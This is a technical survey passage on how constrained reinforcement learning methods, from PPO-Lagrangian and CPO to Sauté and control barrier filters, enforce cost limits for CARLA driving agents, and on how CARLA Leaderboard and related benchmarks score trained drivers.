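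If an experiment aims for the safest possible driver, it makes sense to ignore the reference and set the limit near zero, because nobody would accept a car that crashes in one drive out of ten. Zhang and colleagues argue along similar lines that a driving agent should keep its cost at zero as far as possible.

If the cost limit is exactly zero, the multiplier in a Lagrangian method can rise after a violation but never fall, because measured cost cannot be negative. A few early crashes may then leave the policy too cautious to move. Very small positive limits cause a milder version of the same problem. If each update uses 20 episodes and a collision has a cost of 1, the measured average can only be 0, 0.05, 0.10 and so on. With a limit of 0.01, a batch with one crash averages five times the limit and a batch with none is under it, even if the policy's true risk hasn't changed. Larger batches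 or a cost for near misses make the measurement finer.

The experimenter should fix the limit before training the constrained methods. Otherwise, they could easily choose a limit that only the favoured method meets, even without intending to.

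## How the compared methods enforce a cost limit

CARLA returns a reward and a cost at every step, and a constrained method uses both to improve the policy. Some methods weight cost in the objective. Others restrict each policy update, add the remaining cost budget to the observation, or correct the action before it reaches the car. Their guarantees differ, and most do not cover driving during training.

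Nearly all of the methods use advantages. The reward advantage $A_r(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$, minus the policy's expected return from that state. The cost advantage $A_c(s,a)$ is the same difference for cost. In the examples below, a risky overtake has a reward advantage of 0.5 and a cost advantage of 0.1, so it raises the expected return by half a point and makes a collision ten percentage points more likely.

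PPO, the algorithm underneath many of these methods, drives for a batch of steps and then makes actions with positive advantages more likely. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho A_r,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_r\right)\right]$$

where $\rho$ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the objective gives no further credit for raising a good action's probability by more than 20% in one update. This keeps learning stable but has nothing to do with safety, since the cost doesn't appear in the formula.

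### Lagrangian methods

PPO-Lagrangian replaces $A_r$ in that formula with the mixed advantage $A_r - \lambda A_c$, where $\lambda$ is the Lagrange multiplier. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Drive a batch of episodes with the current policy and measure the average cost $J_C$.
2. Update the multiplier with $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d))$, where $\eta$ is its step size and $d$ is the cost limit.
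3. Update the policy with PPO, using the mixed advantage.
4. Update the two critics, which estimate future reward and future cost.

For the risky overtake, the mixed advantage is $0.5 - 0.1\lambda$. PPO makes overtaking more likely when this advantage is positive ($\lambda$ below 5) and less likely when it is negative ($\lambda$ above 5).

In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) divide the whole objective by $1 + \lambda$, because a large multiplier would otherwise cause very large policy updates. They also train separate critics for reward and cost, because a single critic for the combined signal would have to relearn its predictions whenever $\lambda$ changed.

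Under certain assumptions, Lagrangian methods converge to the best policy within the cost limit, but the proofs don't cover policies from earlier in training. They also require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues point out that many policies may therefore exceed the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

### Why a short run may end too early

Suppose $\lambda$ starts at 0, the step size is 0.01, the measured cost is 0.25 collisions per episode and the limit is 0.02. The first update adds

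$$0.01 \times (0.25 - 0.02) = 0.0023$$

If the cost stays the same, $\lambda$ is 0.115 after 50 updates. By then the overtake's mixed advantage has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.4885, so PPO still reinforces the overtake almost as strongly as it would without the constraint.

The multiplier $\lambda$ needs about 2,170 updates to reach 5, the value at which the expected penalty offsets the reward for overtaking. With 2,000 driving steps per update, that takes 4.3 million steps, or two days at 25 steps per second. A run of one million steps would end with $\lambda$ at 1.15. Readers might conclude from such a run that PPO-Lagrangian cannot control collisions, even though the penalty was still too small to discourage overtaking.

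A real run can be slower still, because the multiplier grows by less as the cost approaches the limit and may not start growing at once. A new policy that barely moves the car has few collisions, so $\lambda$ stays at zero until the policy learns to drive. Similarly, in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017), the Lagrangian baseline for a simulated four-legged robot roughly met its limit until the robot learned to run, around iteration 350, and then the cost rose faster than the multiplier could adjust.

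Starting with a large multiplier avoids the delay but can stop the policy from learning the task. When Achiam and colleagues started it at 1,000 in two simple environments, the policies met the constraint but could lose substantial reward. A larger step size also has drawbacks, described below. The effect of a step size also depends on the scale of the cost. If a collision has a cost of 100 instead of 1 and the limit rises to match, $\lambda$ grows 100 times faster and needs to be only a hundredth as large, unless the code normalises the advantages. A step size from another paper is therefore hard to interpret without that paper's cost scale and number of updates.

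The simplest safeguard is to plot $\lambda$ throughout training. If it is still climbing steadily when training stops, the run was too short to judge the method.

### PID control of the multiplier

The ordinary multiplier also responds too late in the other direction. It is a running sum of past violations, so it is at its highest when the cost finally comes back down to the limit. The large penalty then pushes the cost well below the limit, the multiplier shrinks, and violations return. Stooke and colleagues recognised this as integral control, which engineers know to be prone to such oscillations, and added the other two parts of a standard PID controller:

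$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\,\partial\right)$$

Here $\Delta = J_C - d$ is the current violation, and $I$ is the running sum of violations, which cannot fall below zero. The term $\partial$ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The constants $K_P$, $K_I$ and $K_D$ weight $\Delta$, $I$ and $\partial$ respectively. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives the ordinary Lagrangian method.

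In the example above, with $K_I = 0.01$, $K_P = 1$ and $K_D = 0$, the first update sets $\lambda$ to 0.2323 instead of 0.0023. The proportional part disappears as soon as the cost returns to the limit, which reduces overshoot. The derivative part reacts to a rising cost before the cost reaches the limit. Stooke and colleagues smooth both parts because one unlucky crash in a batch would otherwise make the penalty jump.

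In their Safety Gym experiments, a large ordinary step size $K_I$ eliminated the oscillations, but the multiplier swung between extremes and the final return fell. Adding proportional control damped the oscillations at moderate $K_I$ and kept returns high. But the benefit may depend on the task or the implementation. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning.

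PID control still adjusts a penalty, and it does not guarantee that every policy during training meets the limit. It is also sensitive to the scale of the reward. If all rewards are multiplied by ten, the right multiplier and the controller's constants must be ten times larger too. Stooke and colleagues reduce this problem by rescaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. Learning was then nearly identical when they multiplied or divided the rewards by ten.

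### CPO

Constrained policy optimisation, or CPO, puts the limit inside each policy update instead of waiting for a multiplier to grow. Achiam and colleagues built it on trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which searches for a better policy only among those close to the current one. Closeness is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two policies' action probabilities differ. From the current policy $\pi_k$, CPO looks for the policy that solves

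$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[A_r] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[A_c]}{1-\gamma} \le d \quad \text{and} \quad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi, \pi_k) \le \delta$$

The left side of the cost constraint predicts the new policy's cost from driving data that the old policy collected. The trust region, of size $\delta$, keeps the new policy close enough to the old one for this prediction to be useful.

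A neural network makes the problem too hard to solve exactly, so CPO approximates it. Let $x$ be the change in the network's weights, $g$ the gradient of the reward, $b$ the gradient of the cost and $H$ a matrix describing how quickly the KL divergence grows. CPO then solves

$$\max_x\; g^\top x \quad \text{subject to} \quad (J_C - d) + b^\top x \le 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}x^\top H x \le \delta$$

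If the current cost is 0.08 and the limit is 0.10, CPO picks the step with the largest predicted gain in reward among those that raise the predicted cost by no more than 0.02. The solution contains a multiplier on cost, as in PPO-Lagrangian, but CPO recalculates it from scratch at every update, so it doesn't need thousands of updates to build up a penalty. A line search then shortens the step until the estimates from the batch satisfy the original constraints.

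Sometimes no step inside the trust region brings the predicted cost under the limit. CPO then takes a recovery step, which ignores the reward and reduces the cost as fast as the trust region allows:

$$x = -\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^\top H^{-1} b}}\; H^{-1} b$$

In theory, CPO's protection extends to training. If each update solves the original problem exactly, the next policy satisfies

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

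where $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. The second term can be enormous. With $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon_C = 0.01$, it equals 14. If a collision costs 1 and ends the episode, no policy can have a cost above 1, so the bound rules out nothing.

In practice, CPO's behavior depends on its approximations. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) lists three sources of error: the limited sample of driving, the linear and quadratic approximations, and the numerical method that CPO uses to avoid inverting $H$. Sampling error alone can be serious. If the true collision rate is 10% and each batch has 20 episodes, the measured rate has a standard error of about 6.7 percentage points. CPO may then allow a riskier policy when the current one is already over the limit.

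Achiam and colleagues recommend a safety margin for this reason. In some experiments, they added the probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost, as predicted by a model learned during training. This addition almost completely offset CPO's approximation errors and signaled likely violations before they occurred.

### FOCOPS

FOCOPS, short for first-order constrained optimisation in policy space, starts from the same problem as CPO but avoids the matrix $H$. It first asks what the best update would be if the policy could assign any probability to any action, without being a neural network. If the current policy is feasible, the answer has a simple form:

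$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_k(a \mid s)\, \exp\left(\frac{A_r(s,a) - \lambda A_c(s,a)}{T}\right)$$

The temperature $T$ controls how far the new probabilities can move from the old ones. (The FOCOPS paper writes $\nu$ for the cost multiplier and $\lambda$ for the temperature.)

Suppose the current policy is equally likely to overtake or brake. Overtaking has the advantages given earlier, and braking has the opposite advantages, −0.5 for reward and −0.1 for cost. With $T = 0.5$, the ideal policy overtakes 88% of the time if $\lambda$ is 0, 50% if $\lambda$ is 5 and 12% if $\lambda$ is 10.

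FOCOPS then uses ordinary gradients to train the neural network to match these ideal probabilities as closely as possible. It leaves out states where the new policy has already moved too far from the old one. FOCOPS is much easier to program than CPO.

The ideal FOCOPS update has the same worst-case bound as CPO, but that bound doesn't automatically hold for the trained network. The practical algorithm keeps $T$ fixed and changes the multiplier with the same gradual rule as PPO-Lagrangian, optionally with a cap. FOCOPS can therefore have the same slow start as in the worked example, so a comparison should treat its multiplier's starting value and step size as carefully as PPO-Lagrangian's.

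### C-TRPO

Constrained TRPO (C-TRPO) is meant to keep policies from reaching the cost limit. In *Embedding Safety into RL*, Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024) argue that CPO tends to exceed the limit because the constraint affects an update only when the policy is already close to it. By then, a small error in the cost estimate can cause a violation.

C-TRPO changes the measure of distance that defines the trust region. It adds a barrier term to the KL divergence, with a weight $\beta$, so that moving towards the limit uses up more of the permitted distance. With a logarithmic barrier, an update that consumes a fraction $u$ of the remaining margin adds

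$$\beta\left(-\log(1-u) - u\right)$$

to the distance. With $\beta = 1$, using half the margin adds 0.19 and using nine tenths adds 1.40. If the trust region has a size of 0.01, one update can use only about a seventh of the margin, even before counting the ordinary KL divergence. A policy with a cost of 0.05 and a limit of 0.10 could raise its predicted cost by about 0.007. The experiments used a different barrier function, which worked better, but the purpose is the same.

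If the cost exceeds the limit anyway, C-TRPO ignores the reward and reduces the cost, as CPO does. It continues until the cost is below a lower threshold, which Milosevic and colleagues set at 80% of the limit. This prevents the algorithm from switching back and forth at the boundary.

A policy trained with C-TRPO that starts within the cost limit would never exceed it if costs and updates were exact. Milosevic and colleagues also prove safety throughout training for an idealised version that learns in infinitely small steps. Neither result covers a network learning from noisy batches in CARLA. They say that C-TRPO's performance depends closely on accurate cost estimates. They tested it on robot tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, where it had fewer violations during training than CPO.

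### P3O and CRPO

Penalised proximal policy optimisation, or P3O, goes back to a penalty but charges only for cost above the limit. In simplified form, it maximises

$$J_R(\pi) - \kappa \max\left(0,\; J_C(\pi) - d\right)$$

where $\kappa$ is the penalty factor. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use PPO's clipping in place of a trust region and prove that a finite penalty factor is enough to recover the solution of the constrained problem.

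The lane-keeping example from the beginning shows why this differs from an ordinary penalty. At the original speed limit, the three driving styles cover 100, 90 and 70 metres, with 20, 5 and 0 steps outside the lane. The cost limit is five steps outside the lane.

| Penalty per step | Ordinary penalty selects | Penalty above the limit selects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 metres | Cuts every bend | Cuts every bend |
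| 2 metres | Clips the tightest bend | Clips the tightest bend |
| 5 metres | Slows for every bend | Clips the tightest bend |
| 100 metres | Slows for every bend | Clips the tightest bend |

An ordinary penalty applies to all cost, and its factor can be too small or too large. If the penalty applies only to cost above the limit, the factor just has to be large enough, at least when the optimisation is exact. But in training, a very large factor makes the objective change abruptly at the limit, and a noisy cost estimate can repeatedly push the policy across it.

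P3O's guarantee applies to the solution of the penalised problem, so the policy may still exceed the limit while it learns. Descriptions of P3O also differ in how the penalty factor is set. Milosevic and colleagues describe it as a setting that the algorithm does not learn, whereas *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated robots, describes a version that progressively raises the factor when the policy violates the constraint. A CARLA comparison should state which version it used, because a slowly rising factor could bring back the delay that affects PPO-Lagrangian.

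According to Tomilin and colleagues, CRPO takes a step to improve the reward when the estimated cost is within the threshold, and a step to reduce the cost otherwise. It uses no multiplier or penalty factor. Its cost-reducing steps resemble CPO's recovery step, but its reward steps ignore the cost.

This rule reacts immediately, but it depends heavily on batch size. With 20 episodes per batch and a limit of 0.02, it takes a cost-reducing step if the batch contains any crash and a reward-improving step otherwise. A policy with a true collision rate of 5%, well over the limit, has a 36% chance of a batch without crashes, so more than a third of its updates would optimize reward alone. *CRPO* (2020) proves convergence, including for neural network policies under simplifying assumptions, but convergence does not limit how many crashes occur during training.

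### Sauté

Sauté RL gives the policy a running account of how much cost it has left. Leaving out discounting, the remaining budget starts at $z_0 = d$ and follows

$$z_{t+1} = z_t - c_t$$

The method adds the remaining cost budget, $z_t$, to the observation and replaces the reward with a large penalty once the budget is below zero. Ordinary PPO can then train the policy. For example, a car allowed five steps outside its lane can learn to use them on a tight bend and to drive more cautiously after using them up.

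This limit is stricter than the usual one because it applies to each episode. The driver described earlier, which meets an average limit by committing all its violations in every fifth drive, would exceed Sauté's budget in those drives. In the paper's title, "almost surely safe" means that the limit holds with probability one. This guarantee requires an optimal policy, a sufficiently large penalty and a task in which some policy can always stay within budget. It doesn't cover training, because the learner has to exceed the budget before it can discover the penalty.

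*Sauté RL* shows how a trained policy can fall short of this ideal. In a task where a simulated robot car had to reach goals, Sauté's average safety cost during training was 0.22, compared with 16.65 for a Lagrangian version of TRPO. At least 99% of Sauté's episodes had no cost, so the few remaining episodes must have had large violations, with an average cost of at least 22.

Sauté is a poor match for a cost that counts only collisions. If one collision costs 1 and the limit is 0.02, the first collision exhausts the budget. The extra observation gives the policy no useful information before the crash, and the method amounts to a large fixed penalty for colliding. It is better suited to violations that can accumulate over an episode, such as steps outside the lane or seconds of speeding.

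### Safety layers, masks and shields

An action filter checks each action before the car executes it, without changing the learning objective. It can work from the first training step, so it is the most direct way to prevent violations during training. Its protection depends on how well it predicts each action's effects.

The linear model in SafeRL-Kit's Safety Layer predicts the next cost as $g(s)^\top a + c_{t-1}$, where a neural network outputs the sensitivities $g(s)$. If the prediction exceeds the allowed cost $\epsilon$, the corrected action is

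$$a^* = a - \left[\frac{g^\top a + c_{t-1} - \epsilon}{g^\top g}\right]^+ g$$

Suppose the policy sets the throttle to 0.8, the sensitivity is 0.5, the previous cost was zero and the allowed cost is 0.02. The predicted cost is 0.4, so the layer reduces the throttle to 0.04. If the linear model were exact and an acceptable action always existed, every step would satisfy the limit. But the model has to be trained first, which Zhang and colleagues do alongside the policy in SafeRL-Kit. They use a warm-up period to avoid meaningless early corrections, and the car has no protection during that period.

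Masks remove unsafe actions from the policy's choices. A mask might forbid a left lane change when another vehicle is in the left lane. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) notes that masks are largely confined to discrete actions. A CARLA policy that outputs continuous steering and throttle values would need a new action space to use a mask.

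A shield uses a model of the car and its surroundings to check whether an action could lead to a violation, and if so, replaces it with a safe one. It has to predict far enough ahead to intervene in time. It also needs a replacement action that is safe under the same model, which might be full braking in a simple case.

Control barrier functions, another kind of filter, limit how quickly the car can use up a safety margin. The experimenter defines a function $h$ that is positive in safe states, and the filter requires

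$$h_{t+1} \ge (1-\alpha)\,h_t$$

If $h$ is the gap to the car ahead minus a safe minimum distance, and $\alpha = 0.05$, a margin of 10 metres can shrink by at most half a metre in the next step. At ten steps per second, this limits the closing speed to 5 m/s. With two metres left, the limit is 1 m/s. A car that starts in the safe region stays there as long as the model is correct and the brakes can always keep the closing speed within the limit.

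Distance is harder to control than it appears from the formula, because the throttle and brake change the car's acceleration and affect the gap only indirectly. Li and colleagues account for this with a higher-order version of the method. They also add a learned correction for model errors and adjust the filter's strictness according to the policy's uncertainty. They argue that filters with fixed, conservative rules make cars brake too early and yield too much at busy intersections.

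Filters also complicate training, since the action the policy chose may differ from the one the car executed. If the algorithm stores only the executed action, the policy may never learn that its proposal was unsafe. For Recovery RL, Zhang and colleagues store both, using the proposed actions to train the main policy and the recovery actions to train its backup. A paper should also report how often the filter intervenes and whether it stayed on during testing, because a policy that learned behind a filter may drive badly without it.

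### What each method needs from CARLA

The table lists what an experimenter must supply beyond the reward and cost. The last column applies under the conditions described above, which a CARLA experiment will satisfy only approximately.

| Method | Requirement | What the theory covers |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian, PID Lagrangian | Learned estimate of future cost | Converged policy for the ordinary Lagrangian method |
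| CPO, FOCOPS | Learned estimate of future cost | Each update, with a bounded violation |
| C-TRPO | Learned estimate of future cost, preferably a safe starting policy | Training, in the idealised version |
| P3O | Learned estimate of future cost | Solution of the penalised problem |
| CRPO | Learned estimate of future cost | Converged policy |
| Sauté | Remaining budget in the observation | Every episode of the optimal policy |
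| Safety layer | Learned model of the next step's cost | Every step, including training |
| Mask or shield | Safety rules or a model of the dynamics, and a fallback action | Every step, including training |
| Control barrier function | Model of the dynamics | Every step, including training |

The learned cost estimate is the most common requirement and the easiest to overlook. In *GIN*, a study of constrained driving in CARLA, Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) supplement sparse collision costs by predicting the paths of surrounding vehicles and adding costs when those paths indicate danger. Their learning algorithm already used a criterion based on the worst share of outcomes, which is more cautious than using the average. But they note that this criterion approaches the average when cost signals are sparse, so changing the algorithm doesn't remove the need for a more informative cost.

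A model of the dynamics takes more work. CARLA can report every vehicle's position and speed, but a filter also needs a prediction of what would happen after an action the car has not taken yet. A simple formula may predict the ego vehicle's braking distance well enough. Other road users, especially pedestrians, are harder to predict, and any guarantee holds only for the behaviour that the model allows.

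The fallback action needs separate testing. Full braking is easy to program but can cause a rear-end collision or leave the car in the middle of a junction. Before training, the experimenter can run the fallback from recorded dangerous situations to see how often it avoids a crash.

### The two baselines

The final comparison should also include unconstrained PPO, the reference for choosing a binding cost limit. If unconstrained PPO exceeds the limit and PPO-Lagrangian doesn't, including the cost in training made a difference, but this comparison doesn't show whether the adaptive multiplier was necessary.

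PPO with a fixed penalty uses the mixed advantage $A_r - wA_c$, where $w$ stays the same throughout training. The simplest way to build both this baseline and unconstrained PPO is to take the PPO-Lagrangian code and set the multiplier's step size to zero. Starting $\lambda$ at zero then gives unconstrained PPO, and starting it at $w$ gives the fixed penalty. All three methods share the same networks and PPO settings and differ only in how they weight the cost.

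A fixed penalty has to be tuned, because almost any constrained method looks good against a badly chosen one. Using a simulated four-legged robot, Achiam and colleagues found that a penalty of 1 led to very high costs, while with a penalty of 5 the policies never learned to earn any reward. Testing only one of those values would have shown very little about fixed penalties in general.

One sensible value to try for the fixed penalty weight $w$ is the value at which PPO-Lagrangian's multiplier settles. If that is around 6, the experimenter can train new policies with $w$ fixed at 6 and at a few values on either side. If one of them matches PPO-Lagrangian's return and cost, the changing multiplier was useful mainly for finding the right weight. This can still be an advantage, because testing five weights with five training seeds each takes 25 runs.

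If every fixed penalty does worse than PPO-Lagrangian, adapting the weight during training may itself help. A penalty that suits a car that already drives well could discourage an untrained car from moving, while a multiplier that starts low lets the car learn to drive first. Stooke and colleagues make the related argument that the pressure on cost changes as the agent learns to earn more reward. The fixed-penalty baseline can test whether adapting the weight helps in CARLA, if the PPO-Lagrangian runs are long enough for the multiplier to have an effect.

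## Scoring the trained driver on CARLA routes

A cost limit is specific to one training task, so it is not a common scale for comparing policies from different papers. Shared routes with a published scoring rule come closer to one. A route is a set path through a CARLA town with staged traffic situations, such as a merge, a stop sign or an emergency vehicle that needs to pass. The ego vehicle follows a list of points until it arrives or the attempt ends early.

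### The Leaderboard's driving score

Most of these benchmarks take their scoring rule from the CARLA Leaderboard. For route $i$, the driving score is

$$\text{DS}_i = R_i P_i$$

where $R_i$ is the route completion in per cent and $P_i$ is an infraction penalty that starts at 1 and falls with each infraction. The overall score is the mean over all routes. It generally differs from the product of the mean completion and the mean penalty.

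The formula for $P_i$ has changed. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0* and CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the first two versions multiplied a factor $p_j$ for every infraction of type $j$. With $n_j$ infractions of that type,

$$P_i = \prod_j p_j^{\,n_j}$$

Version 2.0 brought new regions, routes and traffic scenarios, which MattRoweEAIF (2023), in *CARLA Autonomous Driving Challenge 2023, online event and announcements*, presented that August. Version 2.1 took over in March 2025 with the same routes and a different penalty. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives it as

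$$P_i = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_j c_j n_j}$$

| Infraction | Factor $p_j$ (1.0 and 2.0) | Coefficient $c_j$ (2.1) | Penalty after one infraction (2.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Collision with a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Collision with a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 (2.0 only) | 0.40 | 0.71 |
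| Scenario timeout | 0.70 (2.0 only) | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| Driving too slowly for the traffic | up to 0.70 (2.0 only) | up to 0.40 | 0.71 at worst |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

A single infraction lowers the score by almost the same amount under both formulas, but the gap grows with repeated infractions. Five vehicle collisions multiply the score by 0.08 under the old formula and 0.22 under the new one. This can reverse a ranking. A driver that finishes the route with five such collisions scores 7.8 under the old formula and 22.2 under the new one, while a driver that stops after 15% of the route without an infraction scores 15 under both. CARLA advises against comparing scores across the two versions, so a paper has to state which one it used.

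The Leaderboard excludes the share of the route driven off-road from the score. Neither formula has a coefficient for touching a lane marking, so a policy trained to reduce lane departures may improve a great deal without changing its driving score.

A route ends early if the car strays more than 30 metres from it, takes no action for 180 simulated seconds or runs out of time. A collision doesn't end the route, even if collisions ended the episode in training.

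Anyone reimplementing the score should test the code against the formulas rather than the sample output, because the sample output on all three evaluation pages shows a penalty of 0.8 for one red light, whereas the formulas give 0.70 and 0.71. The public server bans entries that use the simulator's ground truth, so a policy that reads other vehicles' true positions, as many reinforcement learning policies do, can be scored only by running the Leaderboard code locally.

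### Why driving further could lower the score

Suppose a driver hits one vehicle per kilometre on a route of $L$ kilometres. After $x$ kilometres, its score under the old formula is

$$S(x) = 100\,\frac{x}{L}\,0.6^{x}$$

Route completion grows in proportion to distance, but the penalty multiplier shrinks exponentially. Setting the derivative to zero gives $x = -1/\ln 0.6 \approx 1.96$, so the score peaks after about 2 km, regardless of route length. The table shows this driver's results along a 10 km route.

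| Distance driven | Score, old formula | Score, version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 2 km | 7.2 | 8.3 |
| 3 km | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| 5 km | 3.9 | 11.1 |
| 10 km | 0.6 | 12.5 |

Under the old formula, the driver's score is twelve times as high if it ends the run after 2 km than if it finishes the route. CARLA reports that participants learned to end the simulation deliberately after a certain share of the route, and it changed the formula so that doing this no longer helps.

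Under the new formula, the score of a driver with a steady infraction rate now keeps rising with distance, but there can still be an incentive to stop early. A driver that has covered 70% of a route without an infraction can stop and keep 70 points. If it expects to hit one vehicle on the rest of the route, finishing would earn it about 59.

The exponential decay also makes long routes hard to interpret. Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, used it to question a published result. Think2Drive, a reinforcement learning planner, had a reported driving score of 56.8 on "official" test routes and solved 84% of individual traffic scenarios on average. The long routes that CARLA provides for Leaderboard 2.0 contain roughly 90 scenarios each. If every failure multiplies the score by 0.65, each scenario multiplies the expected score by

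$$0.84 + 0.16 \times 0.65 = 0.944$$

and $0.944^{90}$ is about 0.006. The expected driving score is then about 0.6 out of 100, which agrees with the 10,000 simulated trials that Jaeger and colleagues ran. They conclude that the reported figure probably came from other or modified routes. The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that the car always finishes, but no plausible correction would close a hundredfold gap. It also shows how little the old score can distinguish among drivers on such routes, since a planner that handles five situations out of six ends up next to one that can barely drive.

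### The normalised driving score

The normalised driving score, an earlier response to the same defect, is meant to stop the score from falling when a driver covers more of the route at a constant infraction rate. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) credits it to *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024).

A simple way to get this property is to use infractions per kilometre as the exponent instead of the total count. The driver in the table above would then keep a factor of 0.6 throughout, and its score would rise from 6 after 1 km to 60 at the finish. This version only illustrates the principle, and a comparison should take the exact definition from Zimmerlin and colleagues. With this version, one vehicle collision on a 12 km route would give a penalty factor of $0.6^{1/12} \approx 0.96$, so a serious crash would barely lower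 the score.

PlanT 2.0 is a planner that learns by imitating a rule-based expert and reads the positions of surrounding objects directly from the simulator. Gerstenecker and colleagues used the normalised score only on CARLA's 20 official validation routes, which average 12.4 km, and used the ordinary driving score on shorter routes. PlanT 2.0 had a normalised score of 28.6 on the validation routes, compared with 61.6 for the expert, although both completed more than 90% of the distance. Its score dropped to 13.4 when they left the validation town, Town 13, out of the training data. They suggest that less varied training data may explain part of the drop. Even so, whether a policy was trained in the test town can matter as much as the choice of method.

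### Longest6 v2, Bench2Drive and Fail2Drive

Shorter routes avoid most of the exponential decay and make failures easier to trace.

| Benchmark | Routes | Average length | Traffic situations | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA validation routes | 20 | 12.4 km | 36 types, many per route | Driving score, plain or normalised |
| Longest6 v2 | 36 | about 1.5 km | 7 types, 5 to 21 per route | Driving score |
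| Bench2Drive | 220 | about 150 m | 44 types, one per route | Driving score, success rate |
| Fail2Drive | 200 | 219 m | 17 new types and their familiar counterparts, one per route | Driving score, success rate, harmonic mean |

Longest6 v2 is practical for reinforcement learning because it uses Towns 1 to 6, which simulate much faster than the large Towns 12 and 13. It is converted from an older benchmark, Longest6, but results on the two are not comparable. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) notes that the original did not penalise running stop signs. In v2, the surrounding traffic can reach 80 km/h, two to three times its former speed. The rules allow training in the same towns, so a good result is not evidence that a policy can drive somewhere new.

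Bench2Drive tests each of its 44 situations on five very short routes. Its success rate is the share of situations that the driver solves, regardless of how severe the failures are. A driver can fail a third of the situations and still have a driving score that looks respectable. TF++, which drives from a camera and a laser scanner (LiDAR), has a driving score of 84.2 but a success rate of 67.3%. If every solved route scores 100, the failed routes still average about 52.

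*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests whether a driver can handle situations it was not trained on. It uses 100 pairs of routes in Town 13. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one contains a standard CARLA situation and the other changes one thing, for example by replacing a pedestrian with an animal or parking a car at an odd angle. The difference in score measures the effect of that change. The rules forbid training on the new scenarios.

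Across seven learned models, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% on the changed routes. PlanT 2.0 was the best learned model on the familiar routes but fell behind TF++ on the changed ones, where its success rate dropped from 85% to 58%. In one scenario, a large wall blocks the road, usually with a life-size photograph of a road printed on it. The four strongest models scored zero in this scenario, down from nearly perfect scores on the matching familiar routes.

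The paired design would suit constrained policies well. An experimenter could measure the cost on both routes of each pair and check whether a policy that stays within its cost limit in familiar situations still does so when one object looks different.

### When the right decision is to stop

A driving score depends on progress along the route, so it works badly where the safe action is to stay put. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) studies this with families of scenarios that vary one measured factor. In its main example, two parked cars leave a corridor with one of twelve widths, from 3.64 metres down to zero. The paper labels a corridor passable if it is at least 2.30 metres wide, which leaves room for the 1.84-metre-wide ego vehicle, its mirrors and a safety margin. Eight widths are passable and four are blocked.

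For each driver, they estimate two curves over the width $x$:

$$P_{\text{go}}(x) = \Pr[\text{the driver attempts the passage}]$$

$$P_{\text{clean}}(x) = \Pr[\text{the driver gets through without contact}]$$

They call the first curve commitment and the second competence. A failure boundary is the width at which a curve crosses one half. Where commitment is high and competence is low, the driver keeps attempting gaps that it can't get through. When the two boundaries coincide, the driver generally attempts only gaps that are wide enough for it. The boundaries nearly coincide for TFv6, a newer relative of TF++, at 2.82 and 2.84 metres. SimLingo, which drives from one front camera with a vision-language model, attempts every width, including the closed corridor, but passes cleanly only when the gap is at least 3.38 metres wide.

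Decision accuracy summarises whether the driver made the right choice:

$$\text{DA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Pr[\text{clean pass} \mid \text{passable}] + \Pr[\text{stop} \mid \text{blocked}]\right)$$

A driver that passes 16 of 24 passable runs cleanly and stops in all 12 blocked runs has a decision accuracy of 0.83. A driver that always stops scores 0.5, and one that always goes scores at most 0.5.

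The driving scores in the blocked corridors show why a separate measure is useful. Each driver made 12 runs, three at each blocked width.

| Driver | Mean driving score | Runs that stopped | Runs with contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | 52.2 | 0 | 12 |
| PlanT 2.0 | 44.0 | 3 | 6 |
| TF++ | 40.6 | 12 | 0 |
| HiP-AD | 39.2 | 11 | 1 |
| TFv6 | 39.1 | 12 | 0 |
| Rule-based expert | 37.8 | 12 | 0 |
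| BridgeDrive | 36.1 | 0 | 12 |

SimLingo and BridgeDrive both hit the obstacle in every run, but SimLingo had the highest average score and BridgeDrive had the lowest. The three drivers that stopped every time fell in between, with averages from 37.8 to 40.6.

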